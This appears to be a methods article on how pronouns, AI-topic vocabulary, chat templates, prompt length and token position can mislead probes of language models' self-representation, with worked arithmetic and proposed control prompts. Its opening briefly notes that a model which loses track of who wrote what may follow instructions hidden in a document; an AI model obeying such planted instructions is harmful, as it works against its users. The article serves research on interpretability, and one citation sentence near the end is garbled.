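# Controlling for pronouns and topic words in probe studies of how language models represent themselves

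## What a self-representation probe measures and what can mislead it

A self-representation probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to test whether the model carries information that marks something as being about itself or as belonging to its own role in a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, point out that a model that fails to track who wrote what may follow instructions hidden in a document. Models' reports about themselves also influence debates about AI safety, and Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found that these reports change with prompt format alone.

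Prompts about the model usually contain the word "you", vocabulary about AI and a chat format, while the prompts that researchers compare them with often lack all of these. A probe that separates the two sets may therefore be detecting a self-representation or just the word "you". A lexical confound is a difference in wording that goes along with the property under study and could explain the probe's success.

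### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared "residual stream". At any one token position, the vector after layer L is a running sum:

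h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. Layer k's attention adds a(k), which brings in information from other positions, and the layer's feed-forward network adds m(k), which it computes from that one position. These running sums are the activations that a probe reads.

Attention carries traces of earlier words forward, so a probe that reads only the final token can still pick up information from the rest of the prompt. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear classifiers recovered a sentence's subject, verb and object from the activation at its closing period. A self-representation probe that reads only the question mark of "What are you?" could therefore be responding to the pronoun.

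Researchers must still choose which tokens and layers to probe, and that choice can determine the result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in the middle and later layers of five models, but in a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they performed near chance beyond the first few layers. For that model, the researchers also averaged the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens. Averaging makes it harder to control for pronouns, because the activation at "you" then contributes directly to the score.

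A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights, w, is a direction in activation space, and the score w·h measures how far an activation h lies along it. Training picks weights that separate labelled examples. Another method takes less compute because it skips training and subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this difference of means as Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ and note that it ignores how widely the examples spread within each set. It also keeps every average difference between the two sets, intended or not, so if one set has more pronouns, the direction has a pronoun component.

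The direction a probe finds can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical task texts in different pairs of announcements, with one announcement in each pair describing a test and the other ordinary use. Two directions built from the same pair, on separate halves of the tasks, were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while two directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37.

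### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe labels correctly. It overstates a probe's performance when one label dominates. For example, if 80% of the prompts are about the model, a classifier that always answers "about the model" reaches 80%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one. Maczan chose AUROC because disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" were sparse in the generated text, and reported 0.82 for detecting them from activations. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that always separates the two classes by a tiny margin gets the same 1.0 as one that separates them by a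 large margin.

Cosine similarity compares two directions by their angle. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a modest value can still mean real overlap. The value also depends on how researchers built the directions. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a "pain" direction from 25 models and compared it with a "fear" direction. The cosine was 0.58 when both directions used the same neutral baseline, but 0.12 when the comparison set for pain included fearful sentences, because subtracting fear from pain pushed the two directions apart.

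Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, so its size depends on which standard deviation is used. Maczan compared how strongly base models (trained only to predict text) and instruction-tuned models in a chat format refer to themselves. On the same kind of prompt, d was 1.67 across single responses and 4.37 across eight pairs of model averages. The second value is larger because averaging removes most of the spread, which shrinks the denominator.

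### Four things that go by the name of self

Studies attach the word "self" to at least four things, and a probe for one of them need not detect the others.

One is the model's role in the conversation. Li and colleagues placed the same text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system (the slot for a developer's instructions), and tested whether activations differed for the assistant's version. They were looking for a mark of whose turn it is, so the text need not have come from the model.

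The assistant persona is the character a model has when it behaves normally. A model that plays a pirate changes its persona but keeps its role, because it still writes the assistant's messages. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play a wide range of characters from a list of 275. They subtracted each model's average activation in character from its average activation when it behaved normally. Moving activations away from the resulting direction made the models more likely to identify as something else.

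In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found a direction they could use to make that model claim or deny authorship of a text. A model's judgments of authorship depend heavily on persona. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote short summaries in various characters and then, back in its default persona, judged whether it had written them. Although the same network wrote all the summaries, the average probability of a yes was 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's.

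Finally, AI as a topic is easy to mistake for self-representation in the sense used here. The question "What is a neural network?" is about AI but not about any particular system or person. Yet stock ideas about AI are also active when somebody asks a model about itself, so a probe trained on such questions could rely on those ideas. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet, the question "How do you feel?" activated an internal feature for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity.

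### The confounds

A pronoun confound arises when "you" or "I" appears mostly in the prompts about the model. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote their scenarios of harm to the model in the second person and their scenarios of a suffering user in the first, so the pain direction might have tracked grammar. To test this, they wrote 60 second-person sentences of praise, compassion and validation. On a scale standardised within each model, these averaged −0.03, compared with +0.43 for harm to the model and −0.35 for neutral conversations. The pronoun therefore cannot explain the whole effect. But the kind sentences still scored 0.32 above neutral, about two fifths of the gap between harm and neutral, and second-person address may account for part of that difference.

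A topic confound occurs when a probe relies on words about AI or introspection. Probes in other fields do rely on vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes built to detect malicious requests on harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of these harmless requests.

The chat template, the fixed markup that labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, can also mislead a probe, even when the wording of the question stays the same. Maczan gave eight instruction-tuned models identical prompts with and without the template. With it, 53% of answers to questions about the model contained a disclaimer and 1% asserted feelings or the like. Without it, 36% contained a disclaimer and 15% made such assertions. A study that uses the template for prompts about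 the model and plain text for the rest would mix the effects of format with those of self-reference.

The prompts being compared often differ in length too. In the test set that Noël examined, prompt length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.595, and in a set of harmful and harmless instructions it reached 0.799. Researchers can sometimes equalise length. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, padded the honest prompts with neutral filler because the prompts that elicited lies were longer. The measured ratio between the two conditions fell from 1.49 to 1.33, but the AUROC stayed at 1.0, so length had inflated the effect but did not account for all of it.

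Token position can mislead when the label correlates with the position where the probe reads. Models do carry information of this general kind. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read from a model's activations roughly how many tokens of its answer remain. Self-representation studies face a simpler version of this problem if the prompts about the model end in "you?" and the others end in a noun. A last-token probe then reads different words in different grammatical positions, and either difference could produce the score.

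### Why "you" is a hard case

A researcher can equalise prompt length by padding, but the word "you" is harder to control for because it is how a prompt ordinarily refers to the model. *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (2025) describes this in terms of deixis, in which a word's reference depends on who is speaking to whom. In a chat, the user addresses the model, so "you" in "What are you?" refers to the model. Replacing the pronoun with a description, as in "What is the language model that is reading this?", removes the pronoun confound but introduces a topic confound, because the question now contains topic words such as "language model".

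The word "you" does not always refer to the model. In "How do you boil an egg?" it means people in general, and in "My sister texted me: where are you?" it means the user. These uses make good matched controls, meaning prompts that share a surface feature with the test prompt but lack the property under study, though the only feature they share is the spelling. A model that handles English well will probably represent a generic "you" differently from a "you" that refers to the addressee. This difference need not involve any notion of self, and a control with a generic "you" may not remove it.

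A prompt can also contain "you" in more than one place. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines how well models predict their own behaviour, and its experiments vary the subject of the final question separately from the wording of the situation before it. In one group of tests, results differed slightly between questions about "you" and questions about a generic AI agent when the description was in the second person, but the difference disappeared when the description was in the third person. Changing only the final question would have left much of the second-person framing in place.

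### A worked example

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of P for the word "you", T for an AI topic and S for being about the model. Let P = 2, T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, so that self-representation has a real but small effect on the score.

| Prompt | "you" | AI topic | About the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are you? | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| How do you boil an egg? | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
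| What is a neural network? | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| What is photosynthesis? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"What are you?" counts as an AI topic because its subject is an AI, even though it contains no technical words. It scores 4.0 higher than "What is photosynthesis?", but only 0.5 of that difference comes from self-representation. Comparing it with the question about eggs cancels the pronoun effect, P, and leaves a difference of 2.0. Comparing it with the question about neural networks cancels the topic effect, T, and leaves 2.5. Used alone, these controls therefore give four and five times the true amount.

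Using all four prompts together does better. Subtract the score of each control from that of the test prompt and add back the score of the neutral prompt, which both subtractions have removed:

4 − 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5

This recovers S exactly. It is the arithmetic behind a crossed design, in which the surface feature and the property under study vary independently.

The table does not quite achieve that independence, because the only prompt with both "you" and an AI topic is also the only one about the model. If the combination has an effect of its own, an interaction I, then the test prompt scores P + T + S + I and the contrast yields S + I. With S = 0 and I = 0.5, the contrast is again 0.5, even though the model has no self-representation.

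Such an interaction is plausible because fiction and chat logs often show people talking to machines, and a model could learn to represent "somebody is addressing a computer" without marking the computer as itself. To separate the two, a researcher needs a prompt that has both features but refers to something other than the model, such as a film scene in which an engineer asks a ship's computer "What are you?" That prompt scores P + T + I, and subtracting its score from 4.0 leaves S, provided that the interaction is equally strong in fiction and in a live question.

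The generic "you" distorts the same calculation. If "you" contributes 2.0 when it refers to the addressee but only 1.2 when it means people in general, the contrast becomes 4 − 1.2 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.3, of which 0.8 has nothing to do with S.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear score splits exactly into contributions from the starting vector and from each layer. But a layer can respond to "you" and to an AI topic jointly, so its contribution need not split into one part for each feature of the prompt. The contrast assumes that the features' effects add, which the residual stream does not guarantee.

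### Control tasks and what they miss

Long before anyone used probes to study how models represent themselves, researchers worried that a probe might learn its task without help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced what became the standard check. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a given word might always be labelled an adjective. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word gets which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

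A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which used random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer were relying on the identity of the word.

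Control probes still catch errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes appeared to find the colours of objects in the activations of six models, but control probes did as well or better in every case. The probes could exploit the short list of about eight colour labels.

Selectivity can detect memorisation but not a lexical confound. In a set of 200 prompts, half might be about the model, with "you" in every one of those and in none of the rest. A probe that detects only "you" will label new prompts of this kind perfectly. Retraining it on shuffled labels lowers its accuracy on new prompts to about 50%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is then about 50 points, the highest possible, even though the probe has found only a pronoun. Shuffling the labels does not reveal this because the model does encode "you" and the feature does generalise. Barez and colleagues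 write that high selectivity indicates that activations genuinely encode the target property. This is a fair claim about ruling out memorisation, but in the same survey they warn that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target, which shuffled labels cannot rule out.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure of the probe, because it depends partly on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the trained model was replaced with one that had random weights. Part of the probe's apparent ability to memorise therefore comes from how easily it can read word identity from the activations.

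Researchers can adapt the idea to a confound they already suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. To control for pronouns in the same way, researchers would shuffle labels among prompts that all contain "you", so they would need to include some prompts with "you" that are not about the model.

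Difference-of-means directions need a different version of the check because nobody trains them on the examples they later score. Noël kept a published construction intact but randomly flipped which prompt in each pair counted as positive. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation, yet they reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. This was partly because the published statistic took the best layer and counted separation in either direction, so the score to beat was well above chance.

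### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can succeed on information that the model does not go on to use. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They describe two ways to test for use. Amnesic probing removes the activation's component along the probe's direction, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and measures whether behaviour changes. If behaviour does not change, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Activation patching moves the component from one prompt's activation into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Steering, which adds or removes a direction while the model runs, is a related method.

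How well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, steering with the direction that had the strongest linear separation scored only 0.156 on the behavioural measure, while steering with an average of four other probe directions scored 0.530.

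Li and colleagues give the clearest example of the difference between decoding a self-representation and showing that a model uses it. Of 25 models, 13 internally marked messages in the assistant's role, but only seven of those 13 could identify their own messages. The mark could be decoded in the other six, but they did not use it to answer. Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models that could identify their messages, and recognition changed with it, which is good evidence that those six models use the mark.

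Steering experiments need their own controls. When Maczan added a disclaimer direction to three models, the rate of disclaimers rose in all of them. A random direction of equal size had little effect in two of the models, but in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the rate by 25 percentage points, for reasons Maczan could not establish.

A successful intervention also does not remove the lexical confound. Suppose a direction consists mostly of P, the part due to "you". Adding it would change the model's behaviour, quite possibly towards talking about itself, because people expect a question containing "you" to be answered that way. The experiment would show that the model uses the direction, but not whether the direction represents the model or the pronoun.

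## Question sets with pronoun, topic and neutral controls

The loosest control for a set of questions about a model is a single question about something else. Anthropic used one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They listed the internal features that these questions activated most strongly, excluding any that "What is the weather today?" also activated.

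The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, here about a million. Each direction is a feature, and its label describes the texts that activate it most. The features were selected by comparing the four questions with the weather question, not trained to pick out questions about the model, so they could reflect anything that set the four questions apart from that one.

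Of the twelve features that remained, four concerned artificial beings: androids and cyborgs, machines referred to as "he" or "she", AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions. Three concerned stock themes in stories about such beings, namely ghosts and souls, entrapment, and characters who realise that they are fictional. The other five concerned first-person pronouns, reported speech, negation, service work and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI. They also cautioned that a feature for harmful AI might be active simply because the model is generating a statement that its training made it harmless.

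The weather question has the same chat format as the other four, so comparing against it removes features that respond to the format alone. It doesn't control for pronouns or topic, because the other four questions all contain "you" or "your" and concern an AI, and the weather question does neither. The "I'm fine" feature would probably respond to "How are you doing?" no matter who was being asked. Another feature, labelled "Chat bots", activated on many prompts in the chat format, but also on passages where people ask Amazon's Alexa "are you happy?" and "do you love me?" It seems to respond to people talking to a machine, whether or not that machine is Claude.

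Feature labels can also be misleading when a feature responds to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a feature that looked like a sign of reasoning responded to the "I" in "First, I need to", even in instructions for coring an apple. A feature that does track AI may not distinguish one AI from another. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares the features that are active when a model speaks as its usual assistant and when it plays other characters. A feature for being an AI was active 94.9% of the time for the assistant and 98.9% for a robot character. A feature for an overeager assistant was active 82.5% of the time for the assistant and 2.3% for the robot.

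### A study of attention with four categories

An exploratory study posted on an online forum used more controls. Its author compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four categories of prompt: self-referent ("Who are you?"), third-person, neutral ("What is photosynthesis?") and "confounders" (discussed below). The study measured attention and did not train a probe.

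When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see. If token j receives weight a(j), the entropy of that spread is

H = −Σ a(j) log a(j)

Entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the weight and high when many tokens share it. The author averaged it over the heads in each layer l and computed a "Role-Focus Coefficient":

RFC(l) = 1 − H_self(l) / H_neutral(l)

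If the entropy is 1.8 for self-referent prompts and 2.0 for neutral ones, RFC is 0.1, so attention is slightly more focused on the self-referent prompts. To find the effect of instruction tuning, the author subtracted the base model's value from the tuned model's:

ΔRFC(l) = RFC_instruct(l) − RFC_base(l)

A negative ΔRFC means that attention to self-referent prompts became less focused relative to neutral ones. A second metric, the "Role Sensitivity Index", brought in the confounders:

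RSI(l) = (H_confounder(l) − H_self(l)) / H_neutral(l)

It showed less obvious effects, and the author's conclusions rest on RFC.

| Model | Prompts | Mean ΔRFC | Layers down by 0.01 or more | Layers up by 0.01 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | −0.023 | 22 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | −0.093 | 26 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | +0.048 | 8 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

The author used fewer prompts for Qwen because of crashes. In Llama and Mistral, tuning moved attention on self-referent prompts towards the pattern for neutral facts, mostly in layers 13 to 18. The author suggested that Qwen differed because its training data contain much more Chinese, which often omits pronouns, so the model may need to track unstated subjects more carefully. Qwen's positive average is misleading, however, because more of its layers went down than up. The average must come from large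 increases in a few layers, and the author saw almost no pattern beyond the first few. The three models also differ in many ways besides language. The author called all the evidence "purely suggestive", which seems right, especially with so few prompts.

Prompt length is also a problem because longer prompts allow higher entropy. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) notes that the highest possible entropy at position i is log i. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over a four-token self-referent prompt and a six-token neutral one. At the last token the entropies are log 4 = 1.39 and log 6 = 1.79, which gives an RFC of 0.23 even though attention is uniform in both prompts. ΔRFC removes some of this effect, since the base and tuned models receive the same questions, but not all of it if tuning changes how entropy grows with length. Dividing each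 entropy by the log of the number of visible tokens, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) does, would bring both values in the example to 1.

In *moe routing distinguishes self referential from generic*, Shorthill initially made this mistake with a related measure. Shorthill studied models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and measured the entropy of that choice. Across 168 prompts, the entropy rose with the complexity of the text (a rank correlation of 0.84). But it correlated more strongly with the number of tokens (0.88), and at the last token alone its correlation with complexity fell to 0.02. Shorthill discarded the first ten experiments.

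The "confounder" category has a different weakness. Its author remarked that the name might be wrong, because these prompts contain "I" and only imply a "you" in the reply. "How do I fix a flat tyre?" would fit that description. The category was meant to test whether attention was sensitive to pronouns, but a control for the "you" in "Who are you?" has to contain "you". A difference between the two categories could therefore be due to pronouns, topic or self-reference.

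Even with better controls, entropy could not show whether a model represents itself, because it measures how widely attention spreads but not which tokens receive it or what information they pass on.

### A fuller set of controls

The choice of control can change the apparent size of an effect. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) measured how similar different models' responses were to one another. The average cosine similarity was 0.657 after self-referential prompts, 0.587 after prompts about consciousness that involved no self-reference, and 0.628 after prompts to write about history. The effect is therefore 0.070 against the topic control but only 0.029 against the history control, which shares less vocabulary with the test prompts.

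A fuller set might start with the test prompt "What are you?", given to Llama 3.1 8B in its chat template. The controls below use the same template.

| Category | Sample prompt | Confound it removes | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic "you" | How do you peel a mango? | The word "you" | "You" has no particular referent; no AI topic |
| "You" meaning the user | A child saw my costume and asked, "What are you?" What should I say? | "You" with a particular referent | No AI topic; quotation |
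| "You" meaning a human character | In a film, an engineer asks a stranger, "What are you?" What is the reply? | "You" in a question to somebody who must answer it | No AI topic; quotation and fiction |
| "You" meaning another AI | In a film, an engineer asks a ship's computer, "What are you?" What is the reply? | "You" and an AI topic together | Quotation, fiction and length |
| AI facts in the third person | What is a language model? | AI vocabulary | No "you" |
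| The model named in the third person | What is Llama 3.1? | "You", while still asking about the model | The model must recognise its name |
| Neutral facts | What is photosynthesis? | Chat format and the form of a question | No "you"; no AI topic |

Even the generic "you" may still partly address the listener. *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers* suggests that the word may have acquired its general meaning because speakers so often use it for a specific listener. If so, a probe that responds weakly to the mango question may still be detecting that someone is being addressed. The costume question is a stricter control because it contains the exact words of the test prompt and its "you" refers to one particular person.

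Unlike the other controls, "What is Llama 3.1?" is about the model being probed. A probe for self-representation should respond to it, provided that the model treats the name as its own. Instructions can change which name that is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. A high score would be good evidence that the probe doesn't only detect pronouns, but it could still be responding to "Llama 3.1" as AI vocabulary, so the same question about another company's model is a useful comparison. A low score would be hard to interpret, since the model may not recognise its name.

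Neutral facts are the weakest control category, yet some studies use no other. Maczan's question set, for example, has only general-knowledge controls, such as a request to explain a combustion engine. A neutral prompt can control for more if it keeps the wording of the test prompt. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a small instruction-tuned model, OLMo 2 1B, "What is it like to be you?" and "What is it like to be a toaster?", 25 times each. Pattern matching classified 19 of the answers about the model and eight of the answers about the toaster as denials of consciousness. Some of the denials may therefore be a response to the form of the question.

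The same question set contains ten groups of three sentences, such as "I feel anxious today", "I run on GPUs today" and "You feel anxious today". Šekrst measured the average log probability per token of each sentence. In the tuned model, first-person sentences about feelings scored 0.87 higher than first-person mechanical sentences and 0.22 lower than second-person sentences about feelings. Each comparison changes only the topic or only the pronoun, but the set lacks a fourth sentence, "You run on GPUs today", which is needed to tell whether the preference for feelings over mechanical statements is specific to "I" or would be the same with "you".

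A researcher can also hold the topic and length fixed and change a single word. Shorthill replaced "a system" with "this system" in 30 pairs of passages with equal token counts, each placed after a paragraph about how language models work. This changed the choice of subnetworks in five models on at least one measure. Replacing "a paradox" with "this paradox" in texts unrelated to AI had no clear effect, but Shorthill tested this in only one of the five models. The "this system" result is hard to interpret because the phrase could refer to the kind of system described in the preceding paragraph rather than to the model processing the text. The forum's moderators also marked the post as insufficient in quality, so the study is best treated as a design worth repeating.

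### Why the quoted AI is the most informative control

The film scene with the ship's computer is the only prompt in the table that also controls for the interaction between "you" and an AI topic. If a probe responds strongly to "What are you?" in a live chat but weakly to the same question in the film, it is probably detecting more than the pronoun, the topic or somebody addressing a machine.

The "Chat bots" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds to conversations with Alexa, so a quoted dialogue would show that it isn't specific to the model itself, while questions about mangoes and photosynthesis probably would not.

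There is also evidence that models track speakers in a way that carries over between dialogues. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, trained probes on conversations in which a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. Qwen3-32B represented earlier characters partly by whether the current speaker or the other one had introduced them, and had no fixed place for those introduced by the assistant. Similarly, according to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker separately, and that the directions for the present speaker overlapped with directions from third-person stories. A probe trained on live questions to the assistant could therefore detect whichever party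 must answer next, a description that fits the ship's computer equally well.

A high score on the film scene is harder to interpret than a low one. The probe may have found only a general representation of an addressed AI, or it may have found a real self-representation that responds to the scene because the model represents a fictional AI as similar to itself. Comparing the ship's computer with the stranger helps narrow this down because the two prompts are identical except for the character, so a difference in the probe's response cannot come from the quotation or the fiction. If the probe responds equally to both, it is probably tracking address in general.

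### What the quotation still changes

Putting a question inside a film scene changes more than what "you" refers to. Šekrst tested the tuned OLMo model on ten statements about consciousness and related matters. The model denied them in 58.8% of answers when asked directly, in 35.6% when the prompt set up a story about a chatbot, and in 2.4% when the prompt asked about a quoted sentence. These prompts also asked for different things, so the drop is not due to quotation marks or fiction alone. Still, changing the frame around the same statement can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

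Prompt length also affects detection rates. In the experiments in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model detected it. When the question concerned a separate entity called "Chat", detection rates were far higher with a short prompt than with a long one. The short-prompt rates were often still significantly below those for first-person questions, but much of the original gap had come from the longer prompt.

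Suppose that the film scene lowers a probe's score by 1.0, whatever the question inside it. A probe that detects only an addressed AI might then score 4.0 on "What are you?" and 3.0 on the same question to the ship's computer. The difference of 1.0 looks like self-representation, but it comes entirely from the wrapping. To measure that effect, a researcher can put a neutral question into the scene: "In a film, an engineer asks a stranger, 'What is photosynthesis?' What is the reply?" If the plain question scores 0, the wrapped one scores −1.0, and the corrected difference is

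(4.0 − 3.0) − (0 − (−1.0)) = 0

The correction assumes that the scene has the same effect on both questions. Another option is to wrap the test prompt too, as in "In this chat, I ask you, 'What are you?' What is your reply?" Both prompts then contain a quotation and are closer in length, so the main remaining difference is that one is fictional. Reading the activation at the end of the chat template, where every prompt has the same markup, also avoids comparing an activation at a question mark with one at a quotation mark.

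This control depends on the model correctly identifying whom the quoted "you" refers to. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 items with "you", half of them with the word inside a direct quotation. All four models did worse on the quoted items, and misleading context often swayed their answers. Current frontier models may do better, but probe studies often use small open models. If such a model takes the "you" in the film scene to mean itself, the prompt is no longer a control. Researchers can ask the model, in a separate run, whom the word refers to in each prompt, and drop the prompts it gets wrong.

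## One word in two contexts: the "glint" direction

If researchers read activations at a word that appears in both sets of texts, a probe can't use that word's identity to tell the sets apart. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the token "glint" in text the model wrote while examining its own processing and in text it wrote while describing a lake at sunrise. The word's meaning, its grammar and everything written before it can still separate the two contexts.

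### Building the direction

Dadfar chose "glint" because it had appeared, rarely but repeatedly, when three frontier models described their own processing at length. In the self-examination prompt, Dadfar told Llama to "Examine your own processing step by step" and to report any "glints", defined as "moments of recognition or activation". In the other prompt, Dadfar asked for a scene at sunrise over a lake, with details about how light "glints off the water". Llama answered each prompt 10 times, and Dadfar took the last layer's activation at every "glint" in the answers.

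The activations from self-examination had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one another, and those from the lake scenes 0.97. Between the two groups the average was only 0.53. Dadfar defined the "introspection direction" as the difference between the group means, scaled to length 1:

d̂ = (h̄_self − h̄_desc) / ‖h̄_self − h̄_desc‖

The similarities within each context are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten answers to one prompt will share a lot of phrasing, and several glints can come from a single answer. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against treating repeated measurements of one subject as independent. If the prompt is the independent unit, Dadfar has only one per context. Another self-examination prompt might give a rather different direction, as happened when Noël changed the announcements around identical tasks.

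### What a similarity of 0.53 means

Dadfar reads the gap between 0.53 and 0.96 as evidence that the model processes the same token differently when it examines itself. Ordinary ambiguous words show a gap of about the same size in sentences that don't involve self-examination. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared words such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the median similarity between the two uses was 0.52. Words with related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, gave almost the same result.

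Changing a word's position and grammatical role had a smaller effect. Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", along with other such pairs, and found a median similarity of 0.81 in late layers.

The near match between 0.52 and 0.53 is partly coincidence, since the models differ in size and 0.52 comes from a range of late layers rather than the last one. Raw cosines also vary widely between models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the average similarity between two words in the last layer of GPT-2 is close to 1. A proper baseline would come from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Still, a change of word sense and topic seems enough to produce a cosine of 0.53 on its own.

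In the lake prompt, "glints" is a verb for reflected light, while in the self-examination prompt it is a noun for a moment of recognition. Dadfar stresses that no target words appear in the prompts for the long self-examination runs described below, but the self-examination prompt used for extraction names and defines "glints". The activation could therefore partly reflect that the instructions have just defined the term.

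The last layer adds a further difficulty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Embeddings* that training tunes the final activation to predict the next token, so sentences with different meanings can have similar activations if similar words are likely to follow. Conversely, the activations for "glint" could differ just because different words are likely to follow, such as "off the water" in a lake scene and "of recognition" in a self-examination.

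### The transfer test

Dadfar next tested whether the direction works on prompts without "glint". It separated 20 introspective prompts from 20 others almost completely, with a Cohen's d of 4.27. This shows that the direction captures more than the two senses of one word. However, Dadfar's two sample prompts, "Examine what happens inside you when processing: 'What are you?'" and "Describe what happens when water freezes", differ in much the same ways as the extraction prompts did.

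| Difference | Extraction prompts | Sample transfer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening verb | "Examine" / "Describe" | "Examine" / "Describe" |
| Second person | "your own" / none | "you" / none |
| Subject | AI processing / a lake | AI processing / freezing water |
| Use of "glint" | Noun, recognition / verb, light | Absent from both |
| About the model | Yes / no | Yes / no |

A direction that tracked any of these differences except the use of "glint" could pass the test. Dadfar describes the new prompts as free of the extraction vocabulary, but they are free only of "glint", not of "examine", "processing" or "describe". Only one of the 40 prompts, a question about CPU architecture, fell where the two groups overlap. Dadfar attributes its high score to frequent use of the word "processing". This is a topic confound, since the question was about a CPU and not the model.

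Dadfar also compared introspective prompts with prompts that deny the model any inner life. Both kinds ask the model to examine how it processes "What are you?", but the introspective prompts scored about 2.4 times as high on the direction. If the direction only marked text as being about the model, both kinds should have scored about the same.

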